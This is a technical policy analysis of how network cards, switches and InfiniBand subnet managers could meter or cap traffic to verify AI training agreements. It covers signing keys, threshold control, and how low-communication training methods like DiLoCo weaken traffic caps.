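AMD sells DPUs for the front-end network and a separate AI network card for traffic between GPUs. The Salina DPU has 232 packet-processing engines that run P4 programs, plus 16 Arm cores, according to a conference keynote by Baldi (2024). AMD says it handles networking, security, storage and telemetry for AI front-end networks. It has two 400-gigabit ports and can serve one or two hosts.

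The Pollara 400 is AMD's card for gradient traffic and shares the company's P4 architecture. *AMD Pensando Pollara 400 AI NIC Architecture and Application* (Chu, 2025) describes how the card uses that architecture. The card spreads packets over several paths, avoids congested ones and resends only lost packets. Because the packets of one message can take different routes, a counter at the card can cover the whole message, while a counter along one route would miss part of it. In December 2025, AMD announced servers with the card already installed.

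Pollara therefore puts programmable hardware on the east-west link, and a P4 program could in principle count packets by destination. A verifier would need to know who can replace that program. StorageReview's *AMD's Pensando Pollara 400 NIC Brings Programmability and Performance to AI Networking* lists a management connection over SMBus, a slow bus separate from the PCI Express connection that carries the data. The server's BMC normally uses this kind of bus, so an administrator might have a route to the card that a tenant doesn't. AMD would have to tell the verifier whether the host's driver can also change the program, and whether the card can sign a statement of which program it is running.

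| | Nvidia BlueField | Intel IPU | AMD Pensando |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host | Depends on the mode; zero trust is strictest but off by default. Astra extends isolation to the SuperNICs | Infrastructure software runs on the card, with a separate management processor | Salina runs infrastructure services on the card; Pollara's isolation is unclear |
| East-west role | SuperNICs carry the gradients; with Astra, a BlueField-4 programs and monitors them | Supports RDMA, but Intel promotes the E2200 for the front end | Pollara carries the gradients; Salina is for the front end |
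| Attestation | Secure boot and SPDM attestation on BlueField-4 | Secure boot; attestation to an outsider is unclear | Unclear |
| Who can reconfigure it | The owner's administrators, through the Arm cores or a BMC; also the host, outside zero trust | The customer, whose software runs on the Arm cores | The hardware is programmable, but who can lock the program is unclear |

### Crashes, outside tests and the administrator's password

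A verifier would need to know what happens when a card fails, but the design documents barely cover this. Nvidia's launch post for Astra doesn't specify what the SuperNICs do if a BlueField-4 crashes during a training run. If they keep applying the last policy they received, training continues but nobody collects the counts. If they stop passing traffic, a fault in one DPU could halt a job on thousands of GPUs. In BlueField's DPU mode, the host stays offline until the card has loaded its rules, but this applies only at startup.

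Evidence from outsiders is also thin. At Hot Chips 2026, Nvidia demonstrated live a BlueField-4 displaying the traffic on all of a Vera Rubin system's ConnectX-9 cards. This is evidence that the monitoring works when everyone cooperates. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, said in *Intel IPU E2200 400G DPU at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) that it had never obtained an E2100 for its laboratory. AMD's *High-Performance Front-End Networking* claims that Salina has about 1.45 times the performance of BlueField-3, but this is a comparison of speed, which is what most buyers care about. A verifier would want a review of each card like NCC Group's review of Nitro, but with the hands-on testing that NCC Group didn't do.

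The weakest point is probably the administrator who holds the management credentials. In its guide to deploying Argus, Nvidia tells administrators to set the same root password on the BMC of every DPU that its management software will control. The administrator also enters the password in a configuration file, so anyone who can read that file can log in to every card's BMC. If Nvidia's Redfish instructions work as written, that person could disable zero trust across the cluster with a short script and a restart.

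Nvidia's management software needs that password to set up the cards, so the shared password isn't simply carelessness in a small test network. A cloud company could restrict access to the file and record who uses it, but, as with Amazon's internal controls, that wouldn't stop a change the company ordered. The company could hand the password to the verifier, but it would then need the verifier's help to repair its own cards, and the verifier could take the cluster offline.

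## Who signs the firmware and who sets the policy

An administrator can turn off zero trust on a BlueField card without forging a signature, because the card runs the same Nvidia-signed firmware before and after, with different settings. Three powers matter to a verifier: signing the code, setting the policy (the limits and permitted peers that the code enforces), and holding the key that signs the card's reports. Different organizations can hold these powers, and on a BlueField they already do.

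### BlueField's boot chain, key by key

The boot chain starts with a public key's hash, which Nvidia burns into fuses on the chip. The key is stored off the chip. At power-on, permanent code in the chip checks the key against the fused hash, then uses the key to verify the first firmware it loads, according to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*. Nvidia's *Upgrading Boot Software* lists the later stages, which end with UEFI (the standard firmware that starts an operating system) and then Linux.

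| Stage | What it verifies | Whose signature counts | Can the owner change the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent code in the chip | First boot firmware | Nvidia's | No, the hash is in the fuses |
| Boot firmware | Runtime firmware and UEFI | Nvidia's, through certificates that lead back to the same key | No |
| UEFI | Operating-system loader | Microsoft's, Nvidia's or the owner's | Yes |
| Loader | Linux kernel | By default Canonical's, the publisher of Ubuntu; also the owner's | Yes |
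| Kernel | Drivers and other modules | Nvidia's or the owner's, among others | Yes |
| Operating system | Applications and settings | Nobody's | The owner chooses them |

Nvidia's control ends at UEFI, which keeps its keys in a three-level hierarchy. According to Debian's *uefi-db.md*, a Platform Key signs changes to the Key Exchange Keys, which sign changes to a list of what may run ("db") and a list of what may not ("dbx"). A BlueField comes with Nvidia's certificates at all three levels, plus a Microsoft certificate in db so that Ubuntu can start.

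An owner can replace all of the UEFI secure boot keys. Nvidia's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)* gives the procedure. The administrator disables secure boot, packs the owner's certificates into a file with a script that Nvidia supplies, loads the file on the card and reboots. Secure boot then comes back on with the owner's keys. Nvidia lists "autonomy" as the advantage, since the owner no longer depends on Nvidia or Microsoft to sign its software. An owner who only wants a custom kernel or driver can enrol a key in the loader instead.

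The administrator can also leave secure boot off, either through a menu on the card, where the default password is "bluefield", or through Redfish, the remote-management interface. Nvidia's *Release Notes Change Log History* says that version 4.5.0 of the card's software made all these settings available remotely and "at scale", and Nvidia's *BIOS Secure Boot Configuration* includes a command for deleting every key in db. These options are reasonable for customers who want to run their own software on a computer they bought. But a verifier who installed a meter as a Linux driver would have to assume that the owner could replace it with another driver that had a valid signature. If the meter were an ordinary application, the owner could replace it without a signature.

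The network chip has stricter controls on its firmware. According to Nvidia's *Secure Firmware Update*, cards with secure firmware check each update themselves and block direct writes to the memory that holds the firmware. They reject an update if it lacks a valid signature, is meant for another model, or is on a list of forbidden versions. A meter in this firmware would therefore be much harder for the owner to replace, though only Nvidia could put it there. A "CS token" restores some of the blocked functions, including writing to the card's registers, so a verifier would want to know who issues these tokens and whether each use is recorded.

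The verifier would also have to check that the card is a normal production one. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide *Software Installation and Upgrade* explains that some BlueField-3 cards have a development key instead and need software signed with that key. Such a card would still show secure boot as enabled.

A verifier would need the same table filled in by Intel for its IPU and by AMD for its Pensando cards. Intel's customers can run their own software on the Arm cores, so the division may resemble BlueField's. It is unclear how far down the chain Intel's or AMD's customers can replace keys.

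### Signed code, unsigned rules

Suppose an agreement limits each card to 10 gigabits per second of traffic to machines outside the declared cluster. Nvidia writes and signs firmware that enforces the limit but reads the number from a settings file. The owner changes the 10 to 400 and restarts the card. Every signature check still passes, and the firmware now enforces a limit of 400 gigabits per second.

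In version 4.7.0, Nvidia changed the default for a group of BlueField SuperNICs from DPU mode to NIC mode, in which the Arm cores are off. Cards kept their last setting if an administrator had ever changed the mode, and the others started in NIC mode. Two identical cards with the same signed software could therefore run in different modes. The change would also have disabled a meter running on the Arm cores of any card still in the original default mode, even if no one intended to cheat.

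To fix this, the card would have to require a signature on the policy too, from a key the owner doesn't hold. The policy would also need a serial number, or the owner could reload an older, more permissive version. As with the BlueField-4, the signed report would have to cover both the policy and the firmware.

Anyone with a copy of the key that signs a card's attestation reports can produce valid reports without the card, even if the card is not in use or was never made. The safest design generates the key inside the card and never lets it out, but someone must still certify that the key belongs to a real card. Nvidia says that attestation on its ConnectX-7 network cards works only on secure cards with production certificates installed. Nvidia has also connected BlueField attestation to its own service for reference measurements, the values that a verifier should expect to see. A verifier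 that used both Nvidia's certificates and its reference measurements would be trusting Nvidia to determine which cards are real and which firmware is correct.

### Old firmware and withdrawn keys

Nvidia's signature on old firmware stays valid even after someone finds a bug in it. If last year's firmware has a flaw that lets an administrator alter the meter, the owner can try to reinstall it. *Rollback protection* stops the device from running the old firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version in which the device keeps a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number.

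Operators, however, want to be able to return to an earlier version. A BlueField keeps two copies of its boot software, so an administrator can install a new version in one and fall back to the other. If the timer is set to 60 seconds, a card that hangs for that long after an update resets itself and returns to the old copy, which is very useful when the card is at a remote site. A verifier would also need the card to enforce a minimum version for both copies. The forbidden list on the network chip does part of this job, but someone has to keep adding each bad version to it.

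*Revocation* means withdrawing trust from a key or certificate. In version 4.2.0 of Nvidia's BlueField software, the new Ubuntu loader revoked the old UEFI certificates, and older images stopped booting. Nvidia's instructions in the release notes are to disable UEFI secure boot before returning to an older version. The revocation therefore worked against an outsider with an old image, but the owner could bypass it by following those instructions.

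Enrolled keys can also disappear by accident. Nvidia lists a fault in which a key update deletes the certificates in db when a card moves from version 4.7.0 or earlier to 4.8.0 or later. The owner then has to enrol them again. If one belonged to a verifier, the verifier would depend on the owner to notice that it was gone and put it back.

Changing keys is slow even when everyone cooperates and no keys have been stolen. Microsoft's 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026, including the one that signs updates to both UEFI lists (Microsoft, *Secure Boot certificates*). Nvidia (2025) announced in its October firmware notes for ConnectX-7 that from February 2026 it would sign releases only under Microsoft's 2023 certificate authority. Customers had until 27 June, about eight months after the announcement, to update their servers, or the servers might refuse to load the card's startup code.

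### Two leaks of signing keys

In 2023, a ransomware group published files it had stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that they included keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a computer runs. MSI could replace the firmware keys through an update, but not the Boot Guard keys, because their hashes are stored in fuses that no update can change, as the hash of Nvidia's key is on a BlueField. The affected machines will accept the leaked keys for as long as they are in use.

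Binarly reported another case, which it called PKfail, in 2024. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, had included a test Platform Key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in its sample code. Manufacturers were supposed to replace the key but shipped it in hundreds of models, and its private half later leaked. Anyone with the leaked private key and administrator access to one of these machines could authorise new keys and run malicious code under secure boot. Binarly found affected firmware dating from 2012 to 2024. Each manufacturer had to issue its own updates, which owners then had to install.

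A leak of Nvidia's root key would be worse for a verifier than for most customers. An outside attacker with the key would still need access to a customer's cards. But the company under inspection already has the cards and administrator access, so it could sign its own boot firmware and install it. A designer can limit the damage by fusing the hashes of several spare keys at the factory and storing the private keys in different places.

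### Who could hold these powers

The vendor is the simplest choice to sign the firmware. Nvidia, for example, knows the code, can test a patch and can ship it quickly. But the company under inspection may be one of Nvidia's largest customers, and the US government can give Nvidia orders. When the cluster's owner also makes the card, as Amazon does with Nitro, its signature gives a verifier no independent assurance.

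Owners mostly set the policy today, which makes sense because they know which machines need to communicate and they bear the loss when a wrong rule stops a training run. An owner who mainly wants to demonstrate good practice could keep control of the policy and publish its settings. But a rule that the owner can change does little to constrain an owner who might cheat.

One government could hold the policy key for clusters on its own territory. For example, a regulator could use it to raise or lower a cap on cluster size. The government would have legal authority over the owner and could require inspections. A foreign buyer would see the same arrangement as giving another state the power to switch off its cluster. Two rival governments checking each other would be unlikely to agree on which of them should hold the key.

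The remaining option is to share control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a processor beside each AI chip. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could control the processor's rules. The companion report on technical options proposes accepting an update only if enough pre-specified stakeholders have authorised it, and different kinds of update could need different approvals.

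### How three-of-five control works

A *threshold signature* lets a group sign together without any member having the whole key. For example, the key could be split among Nvidia, the cluster's owner, two governments and an independent technical body, so that any three of them can sign.

A common scheme hides the secret key, a number *s*, in a curve *f(x) = s + ax + bx²*, where *a* and *b are chosen at random. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.) Each of five holders receives one of the values *f(1)* to *f(5)* as a share. Any three shares determine the curve and therefore *s*, its value at zero. With only two, every possible *s* still fits, so two holders learn nothing about it. To sign an update, three holders each compute a partial signature from their own share, and software combines these into one ordinary signature without anyone having to assemble *s*.

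The joint signature can be checked against a normal public key, so the card doesn't need new hardware. BlueField's UEFI accepts owner-enrolled keys of two standard types, RSA 2048-bit and ECDSA 384-bit, and threshold schemes exist for both. The five holders could therefore put a joint key on a BlueField today. It would add little protection, because an administrator could still turn secure boot off and Nvidia alone could sign new UEFI firmware that ignored the joint key. Joint control would have to start lower in the boot chain than Nvidia currently allows to be much more useful.

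Any three of the five holders can also collude. Nvidia, the owner and the owner's home government, for example, might well share an interest in a lenient rule. Blocking an update also takes three refusals, since that leaves only two holders willing to sign. Raising the threshold to four makes collusion harder but lets any two holders block an update. The choice of holders probably matters more than the number, because five organizations that all answer to one government provide no more protection than a single signer.

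Suppose Nvidia finds a flaw that lets administrators alter the meter. It sends the other holders a patch. One government suspects that the patch hides another change, the other wants a month to review it, and the owner objects to the downtime. All three refuse it, so the flaw stays open. The owner now knows about the flaw and is in the best position to exploit it.

A rule that forces updates could make this worse. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could be required to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, or else block the chip from operating. This would stop an owner from avoiding patches forever. Under three-of-five control, however, three holders who refused to sign could shut down the whole cluster once the update deadline passed.

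The holders could agree on a faster route for emergencies, in which Nvidia and one other holder sign a patch that lapses after 30 days unless a third approves it. Someone would still have to confirm that the patch only fixes the flaw. If the policy is in a separately signed file, a reviewer has less code to check, and the card can reject any patch that would replace that file. This works only if the firmware keeps the policy separate from the rest of the code, so the holders would have to review that part of the firmware very carefully at the start.

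### Public logs of signed firmware

A vendor can sign a special image for one customer, or for that customer's adversary, without anyone else seeing it. A public log makes that harder. The vendor adds the hash of every image it signs to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit undetected. Cards, or the verifiers who read their reports, reject any image that isn't on the list. A secret image would therefore have to appear there, and outsiders could ask what it was for.

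Nvidia already distributes official BlueField boot software through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, a free service run by the Linux Foundation. Customers can all download releases from the same place, but Nvidia could still sign another image and deliver it privately. A log of signed images would reveal the extra image but not what it does. For reviewers to check that, Nvidia would have to let them read the source code and rebuild the same image from it. The log would also have to include signed policies, because otherwise a secret instruction could be put in a policy.

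### Whether anyone should change the rules remotely

The case for remote updates is that nobody knows today which rule will make sense in three years. Training methods change, and a traffic limit written for one method may be useless or needlessly burdensome for the next. Petrie and colleagues argue that updateable rules avoid an accumulation of outdated regulation. Security strengthens the case, since a card that nobody can patch becomes less trustworthy with every flaw researchers publish.

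The objections are mostly about who would control enforcement. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A government could order a vendor on its territory to sign a policy that slows a foreign rival's cluster. The vendor might have no legal way to refuse or to tell its customer, and the card would accept the policy as genuine. Chinese officials have raised a version of this objection to Nvidia's chips.

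Designers can restrict what a remote policy can do. The firmware could accept limits only within a fixed range, so that nobody could set a card's traffic to zero, and could wait 30 days before applying a new limit, to give the owner time to object. Petrie and colleagues also consider a category of irrevocably allowed workloads. These restrictions would make the card more acceptable to buyers, but it would be harder for a verifier to stop a violation on the day it is discovered.

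Accepting patches but refusing policies doesn't protect an owner, because whoever signs the patches can rewrite the code that enforces the limit. The owner's best protection is to decide when to install either. A verifier can allow this if the card accurately reports its firmware version and policy, because the verifier can then see that an owner has refused an update and ask why. This works for metering but is harder to reconcile with gating by an outside authority, since an owner who can decline a new limit isn't really bound by it.

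## Switches and InfiniBand subnet managers compared with cards at the server

Every packet that leaves a network card goes to a switch, so a verifier could measure or limit traffic there instead of at the card. Large clusters have far fewer switches than cards. InfiniBand networks also have a *subnet manager*, a program that decides which machines can communicate. Using the switches or the manager changes how many devices a verifier has to secure and what those devices can measure, but the problem of trust remains because the owner normally controls them too.

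### Counting the switches in a large cluster

Many clusters connect their cards in a *fat tree*, a network with several levels of switches. Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, give the formulas for a three-level tree of identical switches with *k* ports. Each leaf switch, at the bottom, uses half its ports for cards and half for middle switches. A pod contains *k*/2 leaf switches and *k*/2 middle switches, and (*k*/2)² core switches connect the *k* pods. With 64-port switches, the numbers are:

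- 64 × 32 = 2,048 leaf switches
- 64 × 32 = 2,048 middle switches
- 32 × 32 = 1,024 core switches
- 5,120 switches in total, for 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 cards

Every card's cable ends at a leaf switch, so the 2,048 leaf switches handle everything that servers send over this network. In some jobs, most of that traffic never reaches the higher levels. Suppose all 65,536 cards form one ring for all-reduce, and each sends to the next card in cabling order. On each leaf switch, 31 of the 32 cards send to a neighbour on the same switch, so only 1/32 of the traffic reaches the middle level and 1/1,024 reaches the core. Developers have good reason to keep traffic local. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a network in which messages between zones of a building have 15 times the latency of messages within a rack.

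A network needs fewer switches when each one has more ports. Nvidia's manual for its Quantum-3 switches gives 10,368 cards as the limit for a two-level tree of 144-port InfiniBand switches, which works out to 144 leaf switches and 72 above them.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a different layout, which OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. It splits each card's 800-gigabit link into four or eight slower ones, each leading to a separate network called a plane. In the eight-plane version, a leaf switch connects to 256 cards but carries only about an eighth of each card's traffic, so a verifier would have to add up the figures from eight switches to get one card's total. But the cards send equal amounts over every plane by design, so a switch that under-reported would stand out unless the owner altered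 the other seven to match.

### What an Ethernet switch can count, filter and report

An Ethernet switch counts the packets and bytes that pass through each port. It also reads packet headers, so it can count traffic by source and destination, block particular addresses, or send samples to a monitoring server. An owner could, for example, set every leaf switch to drop packets addressed to machines outside a declared list.

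Switches can also measure how traffic changes over very short periods. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), by Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, describes Nvidia switches that report traffic at intervals of between 100 microseconds and 10 milliseconds and produce histograms of bandwidth at a resolution of one microsecond. Engineers use the histograms to find slow servers, because in a tightly synchronised job healthy servers alternate between sending at full speed and sending nothing, while a slow server's bandwidth fluctuates. This is good evidence that the measurements help an owner who wants to fix a network, but Khashab and colleagues didn't test whether an owner could falsify them.

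A switch also can't see traffic that stays inside a server or scale-up domain. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) considers changing the switch chips inside these domains, such as Nvidia's NVSwitch, to copy samples of traffic to a monitoring port. The copying would add no delay to the original traffic, but only the switch vendor could make the change.

If the cards encrypt their traffic, a switch can read the addresses, sizes and times of packets but not their contents. It also can't identify the program that sent them. An RDMA packet includes a number for the connection at the receiving card, but only the machines at either end can match that number to the program that opened the connection. A service that runs on the card and reads the host's memory, such as Nvidia's Argus, can list the programs running on the server.

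The verifier also has to find every network. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has separate switches for east-west and north-south traffic, and its DPUs are only on the north-south side.

### How a subnet manager sets up the network

Ethernet switches can work out routes among themselves. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager does this for the whole *subnet*, a group of switches and cards under one active manager. Nvidia's *Security Overview and Guidelines* and O'Reilly's *InfiniBand Network Architecture* describe its main tasks:

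1. It discovers the devices by sending management packets through the network. Each device reports whether it is a switch or a card and gives its GUID, a 64-bit identifier stored on the device.
2. It assigns every card and switch a local address.
3. It computes paths between the addresses and writes a forwarding table into each switch.
4. It writes a list of permitted partitions, or groups of machines, into each card. It can write the same list into the switch port next to the card.
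5. It sweeps the subnet regularly for new devices, failed links and other changes.

A cabled InfiniBand network isn't ready to use without a subnet manager, according to *Subnet Manager*, Temple University's guide for users of its cluster. The manager can run on an ordinary server or inside a switch. The version built into Nvidia's switches supports up to 2,048 nodes and is off by default, according to the company's documentation. InfiniBand's local addresses are 16 bits long, and fewer than 50,000 of them are available for individual devices. A cluster with 65,536 cards would therefore need at least two subnets, each with its own manager.

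### Partition keys and management keys

A *partition key* keeps groups of machines apart. Suppose the manager puts servers A and B in partition 5 and server C in partition 6. A packet from A to C carries key 5. C's card, or the switch port next to it, finds only key 6 in its table and discards the packet. An application on A can't write key 6 on the packet, because it can choose only from the keys the manager has put in A's card.

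The partition key has 15 bits for the partition number and one for the membership type. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members. An administrator can therefore let every server reach a shared service without letting the servers reach one another.

A *management key* protects the tables. Each device drops configuration packets with the wrong key and can alert the manager. Without this protection, a machine that could send management packets could add itself to any partition. At the weakest protection level, however, a device returns its key to any machine that requests it. A device can also stop enforcing the key if it receives a wrong one, reports it, and gets no response from the manager within a set time. This lets a replacement manager take over after a crash, but it could also help an attacker who had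 disabled the manager. Administrators can keep the protection from lapsing by setting the time limit to infinite.

A separate key stops a rogue manager from taking over the subnet. Managers on the same subnet elect the one with the highest priority, so without the key, an intruder could take control by starting a manager with a higher priority than the real one.

None of these keys creates a digital signature. Nvidia's guidelines describe them as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations. Nvidia's blog post *One-Click Multi-Tenant Security* says that tenants are "cryptographically" separated, but the guidelines are more convincing because they explain the mechanism. Anyone who obtains a key can reuse it, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on RDMA that exploit weak keys.

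### Why the owner can admit or exclude a machine

Whoever runs the subnet manager decides which partitions each machine belongs to. Adding a server's GUID to a partition lets the server communicate with the other members, and removing the GUID cuts it off from them. On a rented cluster, the operator has this power. In Nvidia's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions*, the operator holds the manager's credentials and sets the range of available keys, while tenants can create partitions and attach their own machines. Every 60 seconds by default, a monitoring program compares the actual memberships with the intended ones and corrects any differences. This is a useful check on tenants and on mistakes, but a dishonest operator can change the intended memberships.

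The operator also has to turn on much of the protection. By default, every card is a full member of one shared partition, according to Nvidia's *UFM Enterprise User Manual*. Nvidia's *Infiniband Runbook* tells administrators to enable the management keys on the server that runs the subnet manager. Debian's manual page for OpenSM, an open-source subnet manager, lists a command-line option that turns off partition enforcement.

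The subnet manager's *static topology file* is InfiniBand's closest equivalent to a list of the cluster's members. It specifies which device should be on each switch port, and the manager can refuse to configure a device that isn't listed. Nvidia recommends the file because a compromised card can report another card's GUID or claim to be a switch. In another post, Nvidia calls such impersonation "nearly impossible", which is hard to reconcile with that advice. An inspector could compare the file with the cables in the building, but the owner maintains the file and could put undeclared servers on a second subnet with its own manager.

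A verifier could insist on running the subnet manager itself, which would let it actually gate traffic. But it would then have to handle every failed link and replacement server, and few owners would accept that. It could instead ask only for read access and collect the traffic counters that InfiniBand devices keep. Another key can limit who resets those counters, but the verifier would still have to trust the devices to count correctly.

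### When a switch adds the gradients

Some switches do part of the training arithmetic, a technique called *in-network reduction*. The cards send gradients to the switches, which add them up and return the total, so the cards don't need to pass gradients round a ring. Nvidia calls its version SHARP and supports it in hardware on its Quantum-X800 InfiniBand platform.

Suppose each of four GPUs has a 4-gigabyte gradient. In a ring, each card sends six 1-gigabyte chunks, or 6 gigabytes. With in-network reduction, each card sends its gradient once, or 4 gigabytes. In a very large ring, each card would send nearly 8 gigabytes, so in-network reduction would cut each card's byte count roughly in half for the same training step.

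The difference is greater above the leaf switch. If 32 cards each send 4 gigabytes, the switch receives 128 gigabytes but can pass a single 4-gigabyte sum upwards. A verifier who estimated a model's size from byte counts would therefore need to know whether the job used SHARP. The aggregation manager, the program that sets up SHARP for each job, could supply this information, but the owner normally runs it too.

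In an ordinary switch, the bytes going in should roughly match the bytes coming out, apart from copied or lost packets, which gives a simple check on the meter. In-network reduction also removes this check, because the switch adds gradients together instead of just forwarding them. The switches that Araujo and colleagues describe can break the match too. During congestion, they can drop a packet's contents and forward only the header so that the receiver asks for the packet again.

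A switch that adds gradients must read and change them, so the cards can't encrypt them end to end. A compromised switch could corrupt the model as well as report a false count.

An *optical circuit switch* directs light from one fibre to another, for example by tilting small mirrors. It doesn't read packets, so it can't count bytes or filter addresses, but it can report which fibres it has connected. It can also disconnect two parts of a cluster completely, which makes it a crude but effective gate. The verifier would need to control the switch's connections, or at least have reliable evidence of them, and get any byte counts from the devices at each end.

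### How the options compare

| | Coverage | Ease of bypass | Granularity | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf switches | All traffic between servers on their network, but not inside scale-up domains | Owner can connect servers directly or build another network | Port, address and sometimes connection; not the program | Usually the owner's network administrators |
| Subnet manager | Membership and routes in one InfiniBand subnet | Owner can edit its files or start another subnet | Machine, port and partition; devices keep the byte counts | Whoever runs its server, normally the owner |
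| Endpoint cards | All traffic that uses the card | Owner can add an unmetered card or change the settings | Message and connection; some DPUs can also identify programs | Vendor signs low-level firmware; owner usually sets the policy |

In the 65,536-card cluster, the verifier would have to secure 32 times as many devices if it used cards instead of leaf switches. However, a compromised card could hide only its own traffic, while a compromised leaf switch could hide the traffic of 32 cards. A compromised subnet manager could change memberships across a whole subnet.

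Having fewer leaf switches than cards helps less with random inspections. Suppose the owner tampers with 20 leaf switches, enough to hide the traffic of 640 cards. An inspector who examines 300 randomly chosen switches and always recognises tampering has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the owner tampers with the 640 cards instead, examining 300 cards gives about a 95% chance. The number of devices the inspector must examine depends mainly on the share altered, which is about 1% in both cases. Leaf switches have a clearer advantage if the verifier wants to replace, seal or continuously monitor every device.

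### Where two are better than one

The most useful combination is a meter on the card and another on the leaf switch. Each card's count of bytes sent should match the count of bytes received at the switch port on the other end of its cable. The tolerance can be small, and even a persistent gap of 1% would need an explanation. In a training job on 75,000 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues found that losses fell well below one packet per second per card after the first couple of minutes. At full speed, one packet per second is about one in 25 million.

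To hide traffic from both meters, the owner would have to alter both devices consistently, which is harder if different companies make them. OpenAI has already trained models on a cluster with Nvidia cards and a mixture of Nvidia and Broadcom switch chips. On InfiniBand, Nvidia usually supplies both the cards and the switches, so one leaked key or one order to Nvidia might affect both. In either case, the owner may still be able to change the settings on both devices, or the software that collects their counts.

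Cards also strengthen the subnet manager. Nvidia's InfiniBand cards can block the host from sending management packets, so a tenant with full control of a server can't impersonate the manager. Another setting stops the tenant from turning the block off. Astra offers similar protection on the card by keeping the network settings on a DPU. The manager can then assign partitions, and both the card and the switch port next to it enforce them.

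Neither combination covers undeclared equipment, such as a second card in each server with its own switches.

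## What counting or limiting traffic reveals about training

Even if every network card in a cluster had an accurate meter that the owner couldn't alter, a verifier would still have to work out from the readings whether the servers were training a model. This is easy for ordinary training, which sends enormous amounts of data between servers. It is much harder for newer methods designed for slow links. Most of the evidence comes from calculations and from experiments in which developers trained models over the internet.

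### The traffic of one training step

In *data-parallel* training, *N* copies of a model each compute a gradient of size *S* and combine them by all-reduce. In a ring, each copy sends one chunk of size *S/N* in each of 2(*N* − 1) steps, half to build the sums and half to pass them round. Each copy therefore sends

2(*N* − 1) × *S/N*

bytes per training step. With 128 copies, this is 1.98 times the size of the gradient.

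Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, its gradients take up 810 gigabytes, and each copy of the model sends about twice that, 1,620 gigabytes, per training step. If a copy is spread over 128 GPUs with one network card each, that is 12.7 gigabytes per card. Sending this takes 0.25 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, but 101 seconds if the card is capped at 1 gigabit per second.

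*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that each step of Llama's training took 6.2 seconds. Under the cap, a step would take at least 16 times as long, even if the GPUs could compute and communicate at the same time. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, so the same run would take well over two years under the cap.

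This calculation assumes that one copy of the model fits inside a pod, a group of GPUs with no cap on the traffic between them. Otherwise, traffic between parts of the same copy would also cross the slow links.

### Small pods with a slow link to the outside

Scher and Thiergart propose building clusters out of such pods, of 128 GPUs each. They would cap each pod's total traffic at 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) in each direction, which is 1/128,000 of the total if every card were allowed 1 Gb/s.

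They can set the cap so low because text takes up little space. A token, the short piece of text that a language model reads or writes, needs at most 17 bits. They estimate that a pod reading users' prompts at full speed would receive about 85 kilobytes per second. Ordinary training would need 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, about 1.5 million times as much. To allow for better training methods, they assume that developers could cut training traffic by a factor of 10,000, and they choose a cap that would still slow training about a hundredfold.

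The proposal permits text inference (running a finished model for users) and training within a single pod. It makes joining pods too slow to be worthwhile, though it doesn't strictly forbid it. A developer could still train a small model in one pod, but Llama's training run would take about 19 years.

The cap would also slow normal work. Loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, such as once every 48 hours. A developer could misuse these windows to exchange gradients between pods. But each pod would have taken about 28,000 training steps since the last window, far more than in the experiments described below, and the pods' copies of the model might have drifted too far apart to combine. Inspectors could also allow only incoming traffic during the window, which is all that loading a model requires.

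Images and video are harder to accommodate because they can exceed the cap. A hidden radio is another problem, since a link as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage to block radio signals.

The proposal would enforce the cap with special network equipment, inspections and cameras. A DPU could apply the same cap in software, which would make it easier to adjust, but an inspector couldn't check it by looking at a switch.

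### Training with far fewer exchanges

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) weakens the case for a cap. It works as follows:

1. Every pod starts with the same model.
2. Each pod trains its copy separately for, say, 500 steps.
3. Each pod subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The result, a *pseudo-gradient*, summarises all 500 steps.
4. The pods average their pseudo-gradients, use the average to update the shared model, and start again.

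A pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the pods exchange it once every 500 steps instead of every step. In the Llama example, the 101-second delay under the 1 Gb/s cap then averages about 0.2 seconds per step, so the cap would slow training by only about 3%.

This works only if the model learns about as well as it would with constant exchanges. Scher and Thiergart summarise the two earliest results in the table. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model and tested it alongside INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet.

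| Method or model | Largest size (parameters) | Steps between exchanges | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | 500 | Similar to ordinary training |
| OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | 125 | Slightly worse than ordinary training, and worse still at 500 steps |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 100 | Below Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests, with half as much training text |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 24 | About equal to ordinary training |
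| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 30 | Ahead of LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven tests and behind on five, with about half as much training text |

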